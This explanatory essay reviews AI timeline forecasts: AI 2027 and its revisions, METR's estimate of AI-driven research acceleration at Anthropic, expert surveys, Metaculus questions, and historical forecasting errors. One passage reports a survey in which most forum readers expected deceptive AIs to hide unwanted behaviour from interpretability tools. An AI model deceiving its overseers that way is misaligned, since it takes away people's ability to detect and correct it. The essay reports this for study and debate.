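The extra speed is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months. Starting the count in August 2026 puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

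Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| What changes | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Kokotajlo's medians) | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| Higher requirement | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Higher starting uplift | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
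| Lower starting uplift | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Much lower starting uplift | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The requirement is the hardest of the three to observe, but raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about four months, which is an advantage over the time horizon. The starting uplift matters far more, and it is uncertain even though it describes the present. The values in the table all come from evidence that the forecasters considered. The 4x was the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The range from 1.04x to 1.2x came from a METR trial with software developers, which METR thought had probably underestimated the effect. Depending on which of these is right, the simple model gives dates more than two and a half years apart.

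The growth rate also rests largely on reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than the long-term trend would predict. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

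He correctly argues that staff who exaggerate don't necessarily distort the growth rate. If people report three times the true extra speed in both surveys, the reported extra speed still grows twelvefold. But some of the growth may come from differences between the surveys. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the earlier figure was a median for people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report that February, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

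Kokotajlo's inputs for the time horizon, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a modest reason because, although the methods use different data, he chose all the inputs and the same simulation turned them into dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his.

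### The first model and its errors

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with a separate forecasting model. The model's median date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. He now thinks his date looks better than the model's.

One technical objection is to forecasts that assume faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose that the time horizon takes 4.5 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite in under four years, whereas with a constant doubling time it would always stay finite. A forecaster who assumes such shrinking doubling times will get an early date almost regardless of what today's AI can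 do.

The assumption is somewhat plausible, because a person who can complete a one-year project can probably complete a two-year project, so at some length the extra difficulty may almost disappear. But data from shorter tasks can't show at what length this happens or how quickly. The forecasters said in August 2026 that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". They moved towards uplift partly because that question matters less for forecasts based on it.

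The authors also published an incorrect graph for the first model, showing a curve that the model had not produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged this in February 2026 and compared both that curve and a typical path from the model with what had happened since. Measured at 80% success, METR's coding time horizon had grown at 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph, but at 104% of the pace on the typical path. So the error made the forecast look more extreme than it was, and the real model did well on this measure. Lifland says the newer model is much better tested, though he still moves its dates later to allow for mistakes.

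### Three forecasts for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model replaced the first one in December 2025, and it put full coding automation three to five years later. The main reason was a change in the modelling. The forecasters now assumed that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding. They have since revised the forecast twice for the same milestone:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
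|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added, and a new comparison with *AI 2027* |

The AI Futures Project explained in April that METR had changed its set of tasks and that newer models had kept up the fast growth of recent years. Based on these measurements, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or six months at his new rate. A substantial part of his revision therefore came from changing his mind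 about what the milestone required, which no measurement could confirm.

The August change was smaller. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple uplift calculation, mainly because in the full model progress speeds up as AI automates more research. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the group for the first time, gave January 2029. The ranges around these medians are very wide. Kokotajlo put 80% of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland allowed for possible undiscovered flaws in the forecasting model and a possible shortage of good training data.

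The forecasters also clarified in August that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied the opposite. The August dates and earlier ones may therefore be answers to slightly different questions.

### How AI 2027's own predictions did

*AI 2027* made many predictions about the years before its ending, and its authors have graded them. For each quantity, they estimate how fast reality has moved as a percentage of the pace in the story. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they thought that was a worse guide. In August, with more data, they put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on what they counted and how.

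Individual predictions varied in accuracy. In the story, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The actual best score rose from 72% to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after leading companies reached that level in the story.

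For mid-2026, the authors had predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national effort, but they saw no sign that it had. They had also predicted that the leading American company would be secure against criminal hacking groups, but they doubted that any company was. Their prediction that the best Chinese models would be six months behind was about right, since one analysis put the gap at seven months. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

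Grades like these can also be used to calculate a date. If progress continues at 75% of the pace in the story, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This assumes that a scenario which was roughly right about 2025 and 2026 will be equally right about 2027. The story's most important claim is that progress then speeds up sharply because AI does the research, and predictions about revenue or test scores in 2025 provide little evidence about that. The useful evidence is how much AI already speeds up research inside the companies.

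### METR's look inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment that METR published on 5 November. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

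METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

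METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

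Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It had the right to remove anything not already public, and it told METR that it did not want to help other developers go faster. The redacted evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 1.9 figure comes with a published graph, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for it.

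METR was open about other limits. It said that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like news of fast progress, but Anthropic's chief executive was then calling for the industry to slow down, so it is hard to say which result would have suited the company better.

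In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was more worried than Anthropic, and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some readers questioned whether the graph shows steady acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier ones, and a single jump can look like a faster trend. For example, an index that normally rises 15 points a year would rise 29 in a year with a one-time jump of 14, then 15 again the next year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a jump alone could explain the results for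 the public models, but not for the unreleased models that METR included. So some acceleration probably remains after allowing for the jump, though less than the headline figure suggests.

### Why a doubling would be a large effect

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She was giving her own view and had not seen the redacted evidence.

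Capabilities grow partly because companies train models with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power is still growing at the same rate, better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that researchers would then have to improve their methods two to three times as fast as before.

They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

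rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by four to double the rate of research, and by nine to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that it would have to be about 10 after several months. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

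The estimate depends heavily on the assumed square root. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the exponent on labour would be two-thirds, and tripling the rate would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. But even five is well above the 2x uplift Kokotajlo used for coding in August, even though he thought AI helped more with coding than with research as a whole. If the uplift for coding was already 10x in November, the simple calculation requires only about one more doubling, and the Automated Coder would arrive in about April 2027.

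### The November revision

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the one they had focused on in August. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in August, had then given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much.

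The forecasters took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The forecasters looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

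The forecast still came from the model, but used only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached METR's level by November. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the speed-up in May to be only 1.2 times gave a later date. This filtering is a reasonable way to use new information if the model is broadly right and some of its inputs were wrong. But it keeps fewer than 4% of the simulated futures, all from the edge of the model's range. If the model has the wrong structure, those futures may match November by luck and provide little evidence for the February date.

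Their simpler methods avoid this problem and give later dates. Extending recent progress in research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027, and self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. All these methods depend heavily on data from one company, and several draw on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

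The forecasters also calculated that AI's contribution to progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their August grading, it had been much further behind than most other measures. AI's real contribution is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so at least one of the two estimates was probably badly wrong. This quantity matters more to the forecast than any other, but nobody outside the companies has a good way to measure it.

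### When a revision is a good sign

Forecasters who never change their dates are ignoring evidence, but an outsider should not be able to predict which way a good forecaster will revise next. If she can already tell that next month's evidence will make her date earlier, she should make it earlier now. Over many revisions, her probabilities should therefore go up about as often as they go down. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later once and then earlier three times. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only a slight sign that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

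The cause of each change is more informative. In early 2026, the forecasters shortened their doubling time after METR measured newer models. This was an ordinary update, and anyone could see what evidence had changed and by how much. The December 2025 revision looks weaker because it moved the dates by years mainly on a new assumption about how much AI would help before full automation, and METR's assessment suggests that AI helped more than the forecasters assumed. A single date overstates the precision of a forecast that moves by years when the forecasters rebuild their model.

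The size of a surprise also matters. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that a model is sound and learns of an event to which the model gave a 4% chance. If the event would have had a 30% chance had the model been wrong, her confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 55%

She should then be nearly as willing to replace the model as to adjust its inputs. Given METR's assessment, she would have to allow for the chance that the event did not happen as described. The model would have given a much higher probability to a pace of 1.3 times the historical rate, which METR considered possible.

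Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up six weeks before METR's assessment, and he argues that anyone who made a large revision afterwards must have been mistaken before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, so the AI Futures Project was not alone. Mowshowitz's argument goes a little too far, since a forecaster can give sensible odds and still see an unlikely thing happen. But it is persuasive here because the companies had been reporting rapid acceleration for months, and the forecasters had reasonable grounds to discount those reports but no good measurement to use instead.

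The November forecast will be easier to judge than most. Under the filtered model, there is an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of February 2027. The forecasters' simpler methods put that date a few months to a year and a half later. If no such system exists by March, that would count only slightly against their overall view, which covers the whole of 2027. Slower growth on the capability index over the winter would count more against it, because it would suggest that METR had measured a jump.

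## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and the accuracy of past forecasts

Only a few people calculate AI forecasts, and they read one another's work. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, so one person's mistake matters less. But a large sample doesn't protect against mistakes that most people share. Finding those requires comparing old predictions with what happened.

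### Whether alignment is on track

In the spring of 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. The most common response to the statement that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI was "somewhat disagree". According to Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, most respondents also didn't expect AGI within five years, though they wrongly thought their colleagues did. Respondents who held both views were implying that alignment would take more than five years.

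The researchers were most enthusiastic about testing models and interpretability. They were less keen on having AI solve alignment, which was OpenAI's Superalignment plan. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

AE Studio recruited participants for the surveys in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* by posting on two internet forums, and most were under 30. One commenter, who had given up halfway through the questions, guessed that those who finished were mostly junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Most were therefore not hobbyists, though a year is still not much experience. AE Studio concluded that the field should try more neglected approaches, which is the kind of work it does itself, but the answers would support a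 pause in AI development equally well.

More recent surveys have asked similar questions, but not this one. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed its participants about when AGI would arrive, but not when alignment would be solved. They published 59 responses in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation*. In memos written for the meeting, some participants thought alignment could be solvable and that the worrying behaviour of recent models had largely been fixed. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned. Participants also disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

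The research group CaML polled 14 researchers and a larger number of forum readers in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports that 84% of the readers agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the researchers were almost evenly split. If the readers are right, Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 will be much harder to keep meeting as models improve. But the researchers probably know more about the subject, since some of them work on interpretability.

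### The control problem on Metaculus

One Metaculus question does concern timing: *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. In December 2024 the forecast from 211 people was 1%, the same as for the Metaculus question on OpenAI's four-year goal. It had been 10% in April 2022, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a Metaculus contest.

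The fall may reflect growing optimism about AI rather than growing pessimism about alignment. "Weak" AGI is a single system that passes four tests, including a conversation in which it has to seem human. In April 2022 the median date for it was 2037, which left researchers 15 years. By October 2025 the median on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) was October 2027.

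If forecasters had always put the chance of solving the control problem at 0.7% a year, they would have given it a 10% chance over 15 years and about 2% over three. The shorter period could therefore explain most of the fall, even if nobody had changed their mind about how hard the problem is.

The question also excludes the period that matters most for plans like Leike's, between the arrival of weak AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. If researchers solve the problem in that period, the answer still counts as a "no". This exclusion hardly mattered in 2022, when forecasters expected the period to last about six months, but in 2026 the median on Metaculus was 28 months. Someone who expects AI to do most of the alignment research during those 28 months could answer 1% to this question and still be hopeful that the problem will be solved before superintelligence arrives.

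### AI researchers and two wordings of one question

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed a much larger population, people who recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports their 2016 survey of 352 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

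In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years. From 2016 to 2022 it had moved by only one year. The most obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift.

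A separate group of 774 people estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better could presumably do every job better too, yet the forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

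Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the people asked about jobs gave dates seven decades later than those asked about tasks. One possible reason is that the people asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further off. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

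A smaller difference in wording also changed the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and others gave the chance that machines could do so within a fixed number of years. Answers to the first question implied a date 17 years away, and answers to the second implied one 34 years away.

An even larger effect appeared in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

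Researchers who gave such different answers about tasks and jobs can't have had a settled estimate to report. They seem to have formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Readers can therefore learn little from the date a single survey gives, and "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is a misleading summary of a survey that also produced 2116. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for jobs, so something had changed researchers' minds.

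### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which began in June 2025 and includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

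The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

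The 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, so quoting it without the 20% chance that it doesn't makes the panel sound more confident than it was. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so 62.5% falls around 2057. This is approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

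Asking experts what the panel will agree on is also different from asking them what will happen. An earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each description. On average, they expected 23% to choose rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute first presented the figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after critics objected.

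The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median date of 2033 for AGI. Their definition was in one way more demanding, because it required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of all jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Several said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. The choice of people surveyed probably explains much of why their median was earlier. People who expect AGI in the distant future are less likely to make a career of working on its dangers, and one critic estimated that those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field.

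| Who, and when | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
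| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | "Weak" AGI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | General AI, a more demanding set of tests | November 2030 |

The panel's short-term forecasts already seem to underestimate AI progress. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

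The 3.4-hour forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had originally measured. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks around September 2027. But the experts' median forecast for those tasks was 2030, so either the panel expected progress to slow sharply or it hadn't compared its two answers.

The panel's forecast was less accurate for a test of hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a top score of 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had expected. The test's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

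In 2025 the panel had also put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60%. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Most people who give an event a 60% chance over 15 years don't expect it in the second year, though its happening then doesn't make the forecast wrong.

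### Predictions from the 1950s to 2012

For most of the history of AI, the famous forecasting errors were too optimistic. In 1956 a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. The next year Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Both achievements took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

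Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Disappointment with promises like these contributed to cuts in research funding.

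Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. They had seen machines do things that people find intellectually difficult, such as proving theorems, and assumed that the rest would be no harder. Recognising a face or walking across a room turned out to be much harder to program, partly because people do these things without knowing how they do them.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Such a date is near enough to interest people but far enough away that the predictor won't soon be embarrassed if it is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

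Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople rested on a mistake, though many writers have since repeated it as proof that expertise is worthless in predicting AI. In 2016 Grace pointed out that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" could describe an expert relying on intuition or a layperson citing experts. They agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found that those trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did.

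The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it has another source of bias. The dataset consists largely of public statements, and someone who thinks AI is a century away has little reason to make one. In Grace's surveys, which also reached people with nothing to announce, the forecasts didn't stay a fixed number of years away. The forecast date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 in 2023.

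### Forecasters who were too slow

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions, discussed them in teams and revised them. It has since scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

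Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had placed on results at least as good as those that AI achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
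| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Experts could reasonably blame bad luck when an outcome with a 25% chance happens, but that explanation is much less convincing when the chance was 2.3%.

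The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this to take about 13 years, but it took less than three. Their error was proportionally slightly larger than Simon and Newell's about chess, and in the opposite direction. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score at the olympiad a year later, including on the kind of problem that none of them had solved in 2025.

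In the tournament's questions about longer-term risks, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while experts gave it 3%. Nobody can score those answers, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, notes that superforecasters were better at this mainly because they predicted one another well. They may just have spent more time talking to one another. Rewarding agreement with the group also would not have corrected the error about the olympiad, since the group shared it.

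Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He counts his own March 2025 forecasts as too slow, although critics at the time accused him of believing company hype. Dario Amodei's prediction about code did slightly worse than the rule allows.

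Forecasters who followed AI closely did better in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises how well people who chose to enter one survey predicted 2025. Their median forecasts were about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Most of them expected AGI early, with a median date of 2030.

### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

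Daniel Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each of the following five years. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he anticipated popular chatbots, models that work through problems in words, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on selling AI chips to China.

He also predicted some developments too late and overestimated others. In his story, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described. In his story, AI assistants finally become useful in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by that summer AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open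 questions in mathematics.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025. Its author, Scott Alexander, isn't a neutral judge, because he wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, but the praise is mostly fair. Few people made such specific forecasts in 2021, and most who did were less accurate. But if a hundred people write detailed stories about the future, the most accurate one will look impressive even if its author was partly lucky. *AI 2027* is a better test, because people had singled Kokotajlo out before he published it. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors judged that events overall were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the story.

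### Why the errors run both ways

Simon and the superforecasters made opposite mistakes because they relied on different kinds of evidence. Simon had watched AI go from nothing to proving theorems in a few years, and assumed that pace would continue on problems of unknown difficulty. Superforecasters had learned from geopolitics that things usually change less than people expect. That assumption is useful for predicting whether a government will fall next year, but not for predicting AI progress when the computing power used to train AI grows several-fold every year.

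The milestones were different too. An olympiad medal is a definite target that AI companies can train for once they care about it. "Any work a man can do" covers thousands of abilities, and a machine meets that standard only when it has the last of them. A forecaster can therefore predict too late a date for every individual test and still predict AGI too early. In the 1950s, for example, many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but the machine that did it could only play chess.

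For this reason, success with short-term forecasts may be weak evidence of who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what high scores lead to.

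The forecasting errors people can see are also a biased sample. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong, so a forecast of 1985 has already failed but one of 2116 can't have. When Armstrong and Sotala collected their 95 predictions, every one that had been proved wrong was too early, and this would have been true even if most of the others were far too late. Forecasts on the olympiad questions could be proved too late because AI did win. A list of failed AGI predictions is therefore poor evidence that people who predict AGI soon are usually wrong, though it does show that confident experts can be wrong by decades.

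A forecaster who knew only this history might reasonably widen her range instead of shifting it earlier or later. Someone who thinks a milestone is ten years away could allow for an error of a factor of four either way, giving a range of two and a half to forty years. Such a range may seem too vague to be useful, but it would have included the chess champion, and the same method applied to the superforecasters' estimate of 13 years would have come very close to including the olympiad medal.

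### No scored record for alignment

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be scored against tests that AI systems pass or fail, such as olympiads. Alignment has no such test. If someone had predicted in 2015 that researchers would solve alignment by 2025, most people would agree that the prediction failed, but only because hardly anyone says the problem is solved. If half the field said it was, there would be no agreed way to score the prediction.

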